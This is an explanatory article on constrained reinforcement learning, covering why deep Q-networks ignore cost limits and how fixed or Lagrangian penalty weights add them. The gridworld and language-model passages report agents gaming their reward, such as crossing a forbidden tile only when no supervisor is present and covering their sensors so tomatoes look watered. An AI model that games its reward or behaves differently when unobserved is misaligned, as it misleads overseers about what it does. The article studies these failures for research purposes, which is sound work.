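# Constraints in deep Q-networks: why the standard algorithm has none, and how Lagrangian penalties add them

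## What a deep Q-network learns and what a constraint asks for

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a neural network estimates how much reward will follow each action an agent could take. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers first built the method for Atari video games, where the only goal is a high score. Many practical tasks also have limits. For example, a car should arrive quickly while keeping the chance of a collision small, and a communications network should carry as much traffic as it can while keeping delay under some bound. Researchers call the study of such problems constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning. Its standard model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), adds a second signal, a cost, alongside the reward and limits the expected total cost. A plain DQN estimates only reward, so it doesn't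 account for this cost. The usual remedy is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward. The designer either fixes the weight by hand or lets training adjust it as a Lagrange multiplier.

### States, actions and action values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state s′, whose probability depends only on s and a. A run from start to finish is called an episode. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) sets up a motorway task of this kind in a traffic simulator. Every two seconds the car chooses one of three actions (keep the lane, change left, change right), while a separate controller handles acceleration and the distance to the vehicle in front. The reward is 1 minus the relative gap between actual and desired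 speed, so a car travelling at 80 km/h with a desired speed of 100 km/h earns 0.8 for that step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. We measure its quality by the expected discounted return, the average over episodes of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on.

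Under the best possible policy, action values obey a simple consistency rule. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, turns the rule into a procedure. After each transition (s, a, r, s′) it computes a target

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

with the maximum running over all actions a′, and moves the current estimate Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards y. Suppose the estimate for "keep the lane" is 8, the reward is 0.8, the best estimate in the next state is 9, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 0.8 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.9, and the estimate moves from 8 to 8.09. If the episode ends at s′, there is no next action and the target is r alone.

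Once the estimates are accurate, the best policy is to take the action with the highest estimated value in each state. This greedy policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, except when actions tie for the highest value.

### From a table to a network

Q-learning in its original form keeps one table entry for every pair of state and action. That is hopeless when the state is a camera image or the positions of eighty vehicles. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network with parameters θ, which takes a state as input and returns one number per action. This is why the method suits a short list of discrete actions. Training reduces the squared difference between target and estimate,

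L(θ) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ) ]²

over a small batch of transitions. Gradient descent changes only the θ in the last term and treats the target as a constant.

The transitions in the batch come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first version of the algorithm, already sampled from one at random. Consecutive frames of a game look nearly alike, and a network that trained on them in order would drift towards fitting the most recent experience. Random sampling breaks up the sequence and lets the network train on each transition many times. Old transitions remain usable, even those from policies the agent no longer follows, because the target takes the maximum over next actions regardless of what the agent actually did next.

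In the target, θ⁻ denotes the parameters of the target network, an older copy of θ. If θ appeared on both sides, every update would also move the target, and the estimates could push each other upwards. Some implementations copy θ into θ⁻ every few thousand steps, while Kalweit and colleagues blend a small share of the new parameters into the old ones at each update. The 2013 version of DQN had no separate target network. Mnih and colleagues added it in their 2015 *Nature* article, which later work usually cites as the source of DQN. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) still describes DQN by two stabilisers, the buffer and the target network.

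To explore, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Without this ε-greedy rule, it might never try an action whose early estimate was too low. If some actions are harmful, the agent will sometimes take them at random, so it can break a limit during training even when its greedy policy would respect it.

### The constrained problem

A CMDP keeps everything above and adds a cost c(s,a), a number that measures whatever needs limiting, and a budget d, the highest total cost that a policy is allowed. The problem becomes:

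maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] over policies, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode can turn out. A policy is feasible if it stays within the budget, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. More reward cannot make up for exceeding the budget, and reducing the cost of a policy that is already feasible does not make it a better solution.

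The standard reference for the model is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which studies a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Girstl and colleagues state the problem in the form above, and give each cost function its own budget when there are several.

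Suppose a delivery car makes the same trip repeatedly, and at one junction it can take a short route through the town centre or a long route around it. The short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, where the cost counts how often the car passes a cyclist too closely. The long route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The budget is 1, so a policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most 1. Each trip involves only this one decision, so discounting doesn't matter. A policy that always takes the short route has an expected cost of 4 and is infeasible, while one that always takes the long route is feasible. A policy that takes the short route with probability p has an expected cost of 4p, so it is feasible if p is at most 1/4.

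In longer tasks the discount factor makes the budget harder to interpret. Girstl and colleagues test their agents in a maze where each step inside a marked cell costs 1, with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 5. In the discounted sum, five such steps at the start of an episode use up 4.90 of the budget, while the same five steps a hundred moves later use up 1.79. Kalweit and colleagues object to discounted limits for this reason. To express even a simple rule such as "at most two lane changes in ten seconds" as a discounted sum, a designer has to tune the discount factor to the time window and the penalties to the number of changes. Kalweit and colleagues instead add up the penalties over the next five decisions without discounting. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost its own discount factor, separate from the reward's.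 When the two factors are equal, the expected total of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their expected totals, and Lagrangian methods build on this property.

### Why the cost stays apart from the reward

Making close passes and collisions part of the reward from the start would be simpler than adding a constraint, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for constrained agents, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and doesn't change it. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is more profitable, and the agent will learn it. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and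 the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

A designer can state a collision rate in advance and check it afterwards by counting, but the penalty that would produce that rate is much harder to know. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that no calculation done before training converts a desired level of safety into the correct penalty. They add that a separate cost function can be reused across tasks. A cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot's task is, whereas a reward for assembling one product may not help with the next. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the same policies still satisfy a separate limit, which is what Kalweit and colleagues mean when they call their constraints independent of the scaling of the reward.

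Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one gives an unsafe agent, so the constraint may only move the problem of specifying good behaviour into the cost function. Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that methods which learn rewards from human judgements can learn costs too, and they conjecture that agents will learn "do"s and "don't"s more easily when the two are separate. The first point seems right, but neither point removes the objection, because a feasible policy only keeps c within the budget, and the budget doesn't limit harms that c leaves out.

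### Four kinds of limit

The CMDP limits an average. Much of what people ask of a driver has a different form.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| The average over episodes | E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d | At most one close pass per trip, averaged over many trips |
| Every episode | Σ γᵗ cₜ ≤ d, with probability 1 | No trip uses more charge than the battery holds |
| Every step | cₜ ≤ d at every t, with probability 1 | The car never exceeds the speed limit |
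| The probability of a violation | P(violation during the episode) ≤ δ | The chance of a collision on a trip stays below one in 100,000 |

*Lecture 10* of Poupart's (2025) reinforcement-learning course at the University of Waterloo divides limits more finely, into a grid of six, according to whether they apply to single steps or to totals and whether they hold with certainty, with high probability or in expectation. Wachi and colleagues count seven formulations, some with thresholds that change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. They call all seven CMDPs, but the standard CMDP covers only the first row of the table.

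The delivery car shows how much the first two rows can differ. If it takes the short route on one trip in four, its average cost is exactly 1 and the policy is feasible. But each short trip costs 4, four times the budget, while the others cost 0. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such limits soft because they permit steps whose cost is far above the threshold, as long as the agent reaches them rarely enough.

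*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the agent chooses repeatedly between left and right. Going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and the agent then chooses again. Going right ends the episode. If damage is limited to five units in every episode, the best policy counts its moves, going left five times and then right, so the damage is always exactly 5. If only the average damage is limited, to c units, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) at each choice. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6, and the average damage is again 5, but about a third of episodes exceed 5, because the chance of six or more moves to the left is (5/6)⁶. Both policies satisfy the average limit and earn the same average reward, so that limit gives no reason to prefer the policy that keeps every episode within 5.

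A limit on the average cost comes closer to the last row of the table. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting. If the trip ends at the first collision, the total cost is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of a collision. If the car can drive on after a bump, the expected number of collisions is at least as large as the probability of having any. A budget of 0.01 on the expected number then keeps the probability at or below 1%, but it also rules out some policies that meet the 1% limit. For example, a car that has four bumps on 0.5% of trips and none on the rest meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of collisions is 0.02, which is over the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, with a suitable cost, the average limit implies the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

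Limits that apply at every step suit a DQN in one respect, because a rule can remove forbidden actions before the agent takes the maximum over the network's Q-values (an action mask). In the motorway task, Kalweit and colleagues use such a mask for unsafe lane changes and for the German rule that a car should move to the right when there is room.

Stricter limits usually reduce reward. Wachi and colleagues note that formulations requiring safety with probability 1 tend to produce safer behavior but less reward, and they say the choice depends on the application. Their survey lists far more algorithms for limits on the average total than for any other kind. Most methods for limiting totals, whether on average or in every episode, aim to meet the limit once training has converged. Methods meant to guarantee that a limit also holds during training typically apply it to single steps.

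## Where the limit is missing in the Q-learning update

The delivery car example can test the algorithm with two numbers changed. The long route now has a cost of 1, since even the road around the town has some cyclists on it, and the budget rises to 2. The short route still earns 10 at a cost of 4, and the long route still earns 6. Always taking the short route therefore uses twice the budget, and always taking the long route uses half of it.

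Suppose an agent learns this task by plain Q-learning. Each trip ends after one decision, so the target is just the reward, which is 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one. If both estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, the short route's estimate is 1 after one trial, 6.5 after ten and 9.95 after fifty. The long route's estimate is 5.97 after fifty trials. The estimates converge to 10 and 6, and the greedy policy takes the short route on every trip. The result would be the same with a budget of 0 or 100, because the update uses neither the budget nor the cost.

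Replacing the two table entries with a neural network does not add a limit. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out a DQN's loss and target before adapting it to drone swarms and emergency radio networks. They then note that the standard algorithm "lacks the intrinsic mechanism" to enforce safety limits.

### From the stored transition to the random action

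In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each entry in the replay buffer holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Unless a close pass changes the reward or shows up in the next state, the entry doesn't record it, and no later step can recover it. Girstl and colleagues make few changes to turn DQN into a constrained algorithm, SafeDQN, and one of them is to store the cost as a fifth item. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* also discards information about the reward, replacing each positive reward with 1 and each negative reward with −1 during training so that one learning rate suits every game. A fine of 1 and a fine of 1,000 would both become −1, and the car's two routes would tie.

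The maximum in the target covers every action the network has an output for, including forbidden ones. Kalweit and colleagues use a small decision tree to show why this matters even if a rule later blocks the forbidden actions. At the first fork, one branch leads safely to a return of 2. The other branch leads to a second fork, where an unsafe path returns 3 and a safe path returns 1. Q-learning carries the 3 back to the first fork, so the agent learns to prefer the branch leading to the second fork. If the rule applies only when the trained agent acts, the agent still takes that branch and can then get only 1. Kalweit and colleagues instead restrict the maximum in the target to safe actions, so that branch is worth 1 during training too, and the agent takes the branch worth 2.

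The loss measures only how well the network predicts reward. For the delivery car, it reaches zero when the outputs are 10 and 6, and the greedy policy then exceeds the budget on every trip. A larger network or more data can only bring the outputs closer to 10 and 6. Training can also turn a feasible policy into an infeasible one. If the car tries the long route first, its estimates are 0.6 for the long route and 0 for the short one, and the greedy policy stays within the budget until exploration raises the short route's estimate above the long route's. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest output, whether the outputs are 6.01 and 6 or 10 and 6, and doesn't compare either output with a threshold.

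Exploration causes further violations. The Atari agents began with ε = 1 and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. A car that picks its route at random has an average cost of 2.5, which is over the budget. If its greedy policy were the long route, its average cost would be 1 + 1.5ε, so it would meet the budget once ε had fallen to 2/3. But if the budget applied to every trip, any ε above zero would eventually lead to a violation. Lowering ε may also keep an agent from finding a safer policy. Girstl and colleagues never let it fall below 0.25, and they think this high rate is very likely why their agents found a way around the costly cells in a maze where several other algorithms got stuck.

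Q-learning also leaves the agent's own random actions out of its estimates, because the target is calculated as if the agent will take the best action next. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a task that shows this problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but 90% of its actions are random after it drinks. They tested Rainbow, a DQN with several later improvements, and it learned to drink. Its estimates were calculated as if it would walk straight to the gold after drinking, which a mostly random agent rarely does. When they replaced the Q-learning update with Sarsa, whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, the agent learned to avoid the flask. A driver that makes occasional random moves should likewise keep further from cyclists than one that never does, but plain Q-learning doesn't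 train it to leave that extra room.

### Sums without a record

A designer who wants the car to avoid cyclists might subtract 1 from the reward for each close pass. The estimates then converge to 10 − 4 = 6 for the short route and 6 − 1 = 5 for the long one. The car still takes the short route, because its 4 additional units of reward outweigh the 3 subtracted for its additional close passes. A larger penalty would change the choice, but an action value is a sum, so a large enough reward can offset any penalty. A limit on close passes would rule out this kind of offsetting.

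Adding the penalty to the reward also makes it impossible to tell the two apart afterwards. If each close pass subtracts one unit, an output of 6 could mean 6 units of reward and no close passes, or 10 units and four close passes. Kalweit and colleagues raise this objection to methods that add weighted penalties to the reward.

The agent's input may also omit the cost it has already incurred. In the maze of Girstl and colleagues, the state consists of the agent's two coordinates. Their program keeps a running total of each episode's cost, but it uses the total only after the episode, to adjust the penalty weight, and never passes it to the network. The action values at a given position are therefore the same whether the agent has used all of its budget or none of it. Similarly, the Atari network's input is the last four frames, so it can take account of earlier damage only if the screen still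 shows it.

For example, suppose the delivery car passes the same junction twice on a trip with a total cost budget of 5. Taking the short route once and the long route once costs exactly 5 and earns a reward of 16. But if the state records only that the car is at the junction, a greedy policy makes the same choice both times. It takes either the short route twice, which costs 8 and exceeds the budget, or the long route twice, which costs 2 but earns only 12. To do better, the car would need to observe which visit this is or how much of the budget is left.

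How much the missing record matters depends on the kind of limit. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cite Altman's result that when the limit applies to the average cost, some policy without memory is optimal, if it may choose at random. At the junction, such a policy would take the short route with probability 1/2 on each visit. Its average cost is 5 and its average reward is 16, the same as for a car that alternates, but a quarter of its trips cost 8. The missing record therefore does no harm under an average limit if the agent can randomise, but under a limit on every trip, it forces this car to take the long route on both visits.

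### Limits the agent never received

An agent may break a limit because the designer never gave it the limit, or because the designer expressed the limit only as a penalty, which enough reward can outweigh. To fix the first problem, the designer has to supply a signal for the limit. In the second case the signal already exists, so the designer has to change how the algorithm uses it.

The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues are an early example of the first. The suite has nine tasks on grids of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step and, in several tasks, earns 50 for reaching a goal. Each task also has a performance function, a second score that measures what the designers want and that the agent never observes. The two scores differ in some tasks and are identical in others. Rainbow and A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, each trained on every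 task for a million steps.

| Task | What the reward leaves out | What Rainbow learned |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Crossing a certain tile costs 30, but only when a supervisor is present | To cross the tile when the supervisor is absent |
| Side effects | Whether the agent can move a box back after pushing it | To push the box without regard to this |
| Boat race | Laps of the track; the reward is 3 for each arrow tile entered clockwise | To dither instead of completing the race |
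| Tomato watering | Whether the tomatoes are wet; the reward counts those that look wet | To put a bucket over its head, which makes all of them look wet |
| Island navigation | The distance to the water, which a separate signal supplies | To reach the goal, after entering the water more than 100 times |

Small differences in reward decide these cases. For the side-effects task, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the safe detour 43 points on both scores, and the direct route 45 points of visible reward but 35 on the hidden score. These figures agree with the 2017 rules, under which the detour loses two points for its two extra steps and the hidden score subtracts 10 for a box stuck in a corner. An agent that sees only the visible reward gains two points by pushing the box into the corner, because that reward doesn't include the penalty.

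Failure was almost certain in the first four tasks, because no algorithm can account for a score it doesn't receive. Leike and colleagues concede that the tests can seem unfair, and DeepMind (2017) called the results unsurprising, since nobody had designed the agents for these problems. Island navigation is more informative about constraints. Its designers supplied a safety signal, the agent's distance from the nearest water, and wanted it to stay above zero even during learning. But Rainbow and A2C have no way to use a second signal, and in the words of Leike and colleagues "it just gets ignored". The reported figures may slightly overstate the agents' performance, because the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the training runs.

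Newer versions of these tests use language models in place of DQNs. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and trained models of four sizes on the visible reward. Before training, all the models scored near the floor and showed no comparable gap between visible and hidden scores. With training, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and about 25 on the hidden score in the absent-supervisor task, though the run ended before it had fully converged. We would expect a gap of 15 if the agent crossed the tile once in every unsupervised episode, since the hidden score subtracts 30 per crossing and half of all episodes are unsupervised.

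Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration: the model settles on the shortcut before it ever finds the safe path. That may explain the boat race, where their models earned much less reward than was available, but it can't fully explain the absent supervisor results. When nobody is watching, the safe path earns less visible reward than the shortcut, so without a limit, an agent that had tried both would still choose the shortcut.

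The second failure can occur when the agent receives the limit only as a penalty in its reward. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares two agents on simulated control tasks. One is a DQN with a penalty for unsafe actions, whose weight is adjusted during training. The other has a separate safety check that overrides unsafe actions, so it has no violations by construction. On a simulated quadrotor, the DQN's violation rate was up to 35.40% for the best saved version and 59.35% for the final one. On a pendulum, the final rate averaged 43.49%, with a spread of 48.55 points across runs, so some runs must have violated the limit almost constantly and others hardly at all. The paper proposes the override, and its DQN may have had less tuning. Still, many of the DQN agents violated the limit even though their reward penalized unsafe actions.

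### When the reward alone is enough

One objection is that the rewards in these examples are badly designed. Reinforcement learning starts from the idea that a designer can express any task as a single number to maximise. Roy and colleagues, following Sutton and Barto's textbook, call this the reward hypothesis. On this view, a car that passes cyclists too closely needs a better reward, and the algorithm can stay as it is.

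The reply is right whenever the policy with the highest reward happens to be feasible. That policy also solves the constrained problem, because no feasible policy can earn more. If the long route earned 11 instead of 6, Q-learning would take it on every trip, at a cost of 1, and adding a constraint would change nothing. Island navigation comes close to this case. A robot that enters the water never reaches the goal, which is worth 50 points, so Rainbow eventually learned to reach it by land just by maximizing reward, although only after many failures.

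Even so, training can arrive at an infeasible policy even when the best policy under the reward is feasible. When Çağatan and Zhao trained their smaller models on the island, the models hadn't found the goal and learned to walk into the water, because ending the episode early saved them the loss of 1 per step. The condition can also stop holding. If roadworks cut the long route's reward from 11 to 9, a car that keeps learning will lower its estimate and switch to the short route, with a cost of 4. The training loss doesn't show this, so the designer has to count close passes separately to notice it.

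Roy and colleagues tested how well reward design could make an agent meet behavioural requirements while reaching a goal in a video-game arena. The agent had continuous controls, so it wasn't a DQN, but its reward had the same form, a task reward minus weighted penalties. When the only requirement was to look at a marker 90% of the time, all seven penalty weights they tried gave a feasible policy, and many of these policies also did well at reaching the goal. Looking at the marker hardly interfered with the task, but staying out of lava 99% of the time interfered much more. With both requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations of weights gave a feasible policy that performed well. With a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of 343 combinations did. They argue that a suitable reward may exist for every task but may be too complicated for a person to write down.

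## Fixed penalties in the reward

The simplest way to make a DQN respond to cost is to subtract the cost from the reward. The designer chooses a weight λ before training and replaces each reward r with the penalised reward r − λc. The target becomes

y = r − λc + γ max Q(s′,a′)

and nothing else in the algorithm changes. If the environment does the subtraction, the replay buffer doesn't need a separate entry for the cost, because the penalised reward takes the place of the original one. Girstl and colleagues train an ordinary Q-network on this quantity in SafeDQN, although their λ isn't fixed.

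When reward and cost share a discount factor, the agent's objective is

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − λ E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

The budget d isn't in this expression, and adding it wouldn't help. Penalising "total cost minus d" would add the same amount, λd, to every policy's score and leave their ranking unchanged. The weight therefore sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost, and the total cost is whatever follows from that rate. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise this objection to fixed penalties throughout deep learning. They add that lowering a coefficient can look like routine tuning even though it relaxes the requirement, whereas raising a stated limit relaxes it openly. Peng and colleagues likewise warn that penalty terms trade objectives off against each other and can't guarantee limits that must hold at every moment.

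### The crossing point

For the delivery car, the penalised value of the short route is 10 − 4λ and that of the long route is 6 − λ. With λ = 1, as in the earlier calculation, the car still takes the short route. With λ = 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the car takes the long route. The two values are equal at λ = 4/3, because the short route earns 4 more units of reward but has 3 more close passes. The car takes the short route whenever the penalty for each close pass is less than 4/3 of a unit of reward.

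This calculation doesn't use the budget. A car with λ = 2 would take the long route whether the budget were 5 or 0.5. With a budget of 5, it would give up 4 units of reward unnecessarily, and with a budget of 0.5, it would break the limit.

If a programmer switched from euros to ten-cent units, all rewards would be multiplied by ten. The values would become 100 − 4λ and 60 − λ, which cross at λ = 13.3. With the old weight of 2, they would be 92 and 58, so the car would go back to the short route, although the roads and the cyclists are the same. Scaling up the cost instead lowers the crossing point, and scaling it down raises it. With the original rewards, counting each close pass as half a unit would double the crossing point to 8/3. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) confirms this in an experiment where the agent needed a larger weight to behave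 about as safely when the cost for entering a hole was smaller.

In a longer task, the designer doesn't know in advance what reward and cost each policy will collect, and so can't calculate the crossing point before training. They can still check which outcomes a reward function favours. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this for nine published reward functions by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to the drive that ended in a crash.

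The same study then calculated the collision rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Suppose a completed trip is worth 100, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −K. If a fraction p of trips succeeds, the two options are equal when 100p = K(1 − p), so K is 100 times the number of completed trips per crash. For parking to be the better option whenever crashes are more frequent than one in 100,000 trips, K has to be about 10 million. The published penalties were far smaller. Even with the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would have scored higher than parking until the crash rate reached 2,000 times the study's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

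### Too small and too large

If the weight is too small, the agent keeps breaking the limit because doing so still earns more reward after the penalty. A weight that is too large can make every useful action score worse than doing nothing. Suppose the delivery car can also stay at the depot, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The long route is worth 6 − λ, so the car never leaves if λ is above 6. Only weights between 4/3 and 6 produce deliveries within the budget, and the designer doesn't know either end of that range beforehand.

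*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) shows the effects of setting the penalty weight too low and too high in the same task. It derives a suitable weight of about 10.5 from a theorem. With a tenth of that weight (1.05), the agents violated the state constraints more often, and with ten times that weight (105), they needed more actions to finish.

The symptoms depend on the task, because doing nothing isn't always safe. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to heat a simulated house in Brussels. The reward was minus the energy used, minus a weight times the number of degrees by which the house was too cold or too warm. At the lowest weights, the best policy was to leave the heating off, and discomfort over a two-week test came to 2,390 kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour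 is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. At a weight of 2, discomfort was 13 or 14 kelvin-hours, depending on the algorithm. At 100, it was 4 or 5, but the controllers used 33% to 47% more energy than at 2. Most of the change in energy use happened between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, a range nobody could have worked out from the comfort limits alone.

The two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, learn action values as a DQN does but choose continuous actions, so the figures don't carry over directly to a DQN. But Liebeskind and colleagues took the unusual care of tuning the other training settings separately for every weight in the sweep, so the differences are less likely to come from poor training at some weights.

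Finding a good penalty weight usually means training an agent, measuring its cost and trying again. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. Even a search that halved the range of penalty weights each time took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target. The search becomes much larger when there are several limits. Roy and colleagues tried 343 combinations of three weights in their video-game arena, each trained for 3 million steps, or about a billion steps in total. Kalweit and colleagues searched 50 settings of the penalty weights for lane changing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards used trial and error.

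The effect of a penalty also can't be predicted from the size of its weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a test of a policy-gradient method in which the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum.

### Why very large penalties are hard to learn from

A designer who cares much more about safety than about reward might choose a very large penalty weight. A DQN may fail to find the best policy under that weight, even when that policy is the right one.

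If a route earns 10 and ends in a collision, with a cost of 1, on 1% of trips, then with λ = 10,000 its true penalised value is 10 − 100 = −90. But the network's training target is 10 on 99 trips in 100 and −9,990 on the other. About 72% of random batches of 32 such trips contain no collision, and those batches push the estimate up towards 10. When a batch contains a collision, the error is around 10,000, and the update is large because the gradient of the squared loss is proportional to the error. In a table with a learning rate of 0.1, a single collision would move an estimate of 10 to −990, eleven times the true value. The greedy policy would then avoid the route, and only random exploration would supply the collision-free trips needed to correct the estimate. In a network, the update also distorts the estimates for other states and actions, because the same parameters produce them.

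*CSPO* (2026), a paper on policy-gradient methods, also warns in general terms that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of the gradients and make agents too cautious. The algorithm in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps its penalty factor to keep gradients from exploding.

Limiting the size of each update creates a different problem. Mnih and colleagues clipped the error to between −1 and 1 in their 2015 DQN. On the route above, a collision then lowers the estimate no more than an error of 1 would. The upward and downward updates balance when the estimate is about 9.99, whether λ is 100 or 10,000, so the penalty has almost no effect on the estimate.

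Another option, which Poupart presents in his lecture, is to penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the budget, max(0, expected cost − d). For the delivery car, the short route exceeds the budget by 2, so its value is 10 − 2λ, while the long route keeps its value of 6 at every λ. Raising λ can then no longer send the car back to the depot. But this method is harder to fit into a DQN, because whether a policy exceeds an average budget depends on many trips, and a single stored transition doesn't contain that information. The delivery example avoids this problem only because each trip is one decision with a known cost.

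### DQNs with preset weights

If training always found the best policy, raising the weight could never increase the expected cost. Let policy A, with expected reward R_A and expected cost C_A, be the best at weight λ₁, and let policy B be the best at a larger weight λ₂. Then

R_A − λ₁C_A ≥ R_B − λ₁C_B and R_B − λ₂C_B ≥ R_A − λ₂C_A

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C_A − C_B) ≥ 0, so C_B is no larger than C_A. If an experiment shows more violations at a larger weight, the training is probably the cause.

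A larger penalty weight does not always make agents satisfy their constraints more often. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), which uses a policy-gradient method, reports that the rate at which agents stayed within their constraints rose from 39.8% at a weight of 100 to 79.7% at 350, then fell to 49.2% at 1,000.

Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues found something similar with DQNs in an older paper, *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019). They used penalised DQNs as a baseline for their own method, which first learns which actions are safe and then trains a DQN on only those actions. They tried three preset penalty weights in each of three tasks. In Circuit (weights 0, 20 and 200), a car with 15 combinations of steering and acceleration had to complete a lap without hitting the wall. In Jam,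 the agent had to leave a room while avoiding eight randomly moving obstacles. In Point Gather (weights 1, 10 and 50), it collected apples among bombs.

Maeda and colleagues started every run for Jam at a weight of 5 and raised it gradually, so that the agent would learn to head for the exit before it learned to avoid collisions. They list the final weights as 5, 50 and 500 in one place and as 1, 10 and 50 in another, and report results for 5 and 500.

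| Task | Weight | Average reward | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 0 | 1,432 | 0.05 |
| Circuit | 200 | 933 | 0.40 |
| Jam, 8 obstacles | 5 | 47.1 | 0.38 |
| Jam, 8 obstacles | 500 | −1.0 | 0.24 |

On Circuit, the agent with the larger weight earned less reward and crashed eight times as often. Even with a weight of 0, the task's own reward subtracted 200 points per collision, compared with the 1,250 points it gave for a full lap. The extra penalty seems to have disrupted learning in a task where the original reward was nearly sufficient. On Jam, the larger weight reduced crashes, but the agent lost almost all of its reward and still crashed on about a quarter of its runs. Standing still may not have prevented many crashes, because the obstacles kept moving. In Point Gather, a penalised DQN earned more reward than the method of Maeda and colleagues but crashed in about 80%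 of episodes. Their method had no crashes in the settings shown in the table, where it earned rewards of 1,439 and 69.1.

These baselines are now seven years old, and Maeda and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They tried weights in steps of about ten, so they may also have missed a good one.

Researchers still train DQNs on rewards of this form. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed an agent in simulated cafés and shops where the other occupants follow an arbitrary local rule, such as using only one of the doors. The agent can break the rule, but doing so brings a public sanction. Its reward is the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each sanction. As one baseline, they trained a separate DQN for a million steps on each of 50 rules.

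A penalty can also keep an agent from doing the task at all. In the experiments of *RLVP* (2026), agents that received a penalty but no reward for the outcome ended every run with zero success. The paper calls this the "inaction trap", in which the agent avoids every penalty but achieves nothing.

Early in training, an agent acts mostly at random, so it breaks rules often and rarely reaches a goal. Waiting can then look like the best choice, even if a skilled agent could do far better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* therefore suggests starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its intended value as the driving improves. Maeda and colleagues did something similar in Jam, but their results at a weight of 500 suggest that a gradual increase doesn't make up for a badly chosen final weight.

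### When a fixed weight is enough

Sometimes the designer wants a trade-off. If the reward is a delivery firm's revenue and the cost is its fuel spending, both in euros, the right weight is 1 and a separate fuel budget would only reduce profit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such cases from their criticism because a penalty suits a preference that people are willing to trade against other goals.

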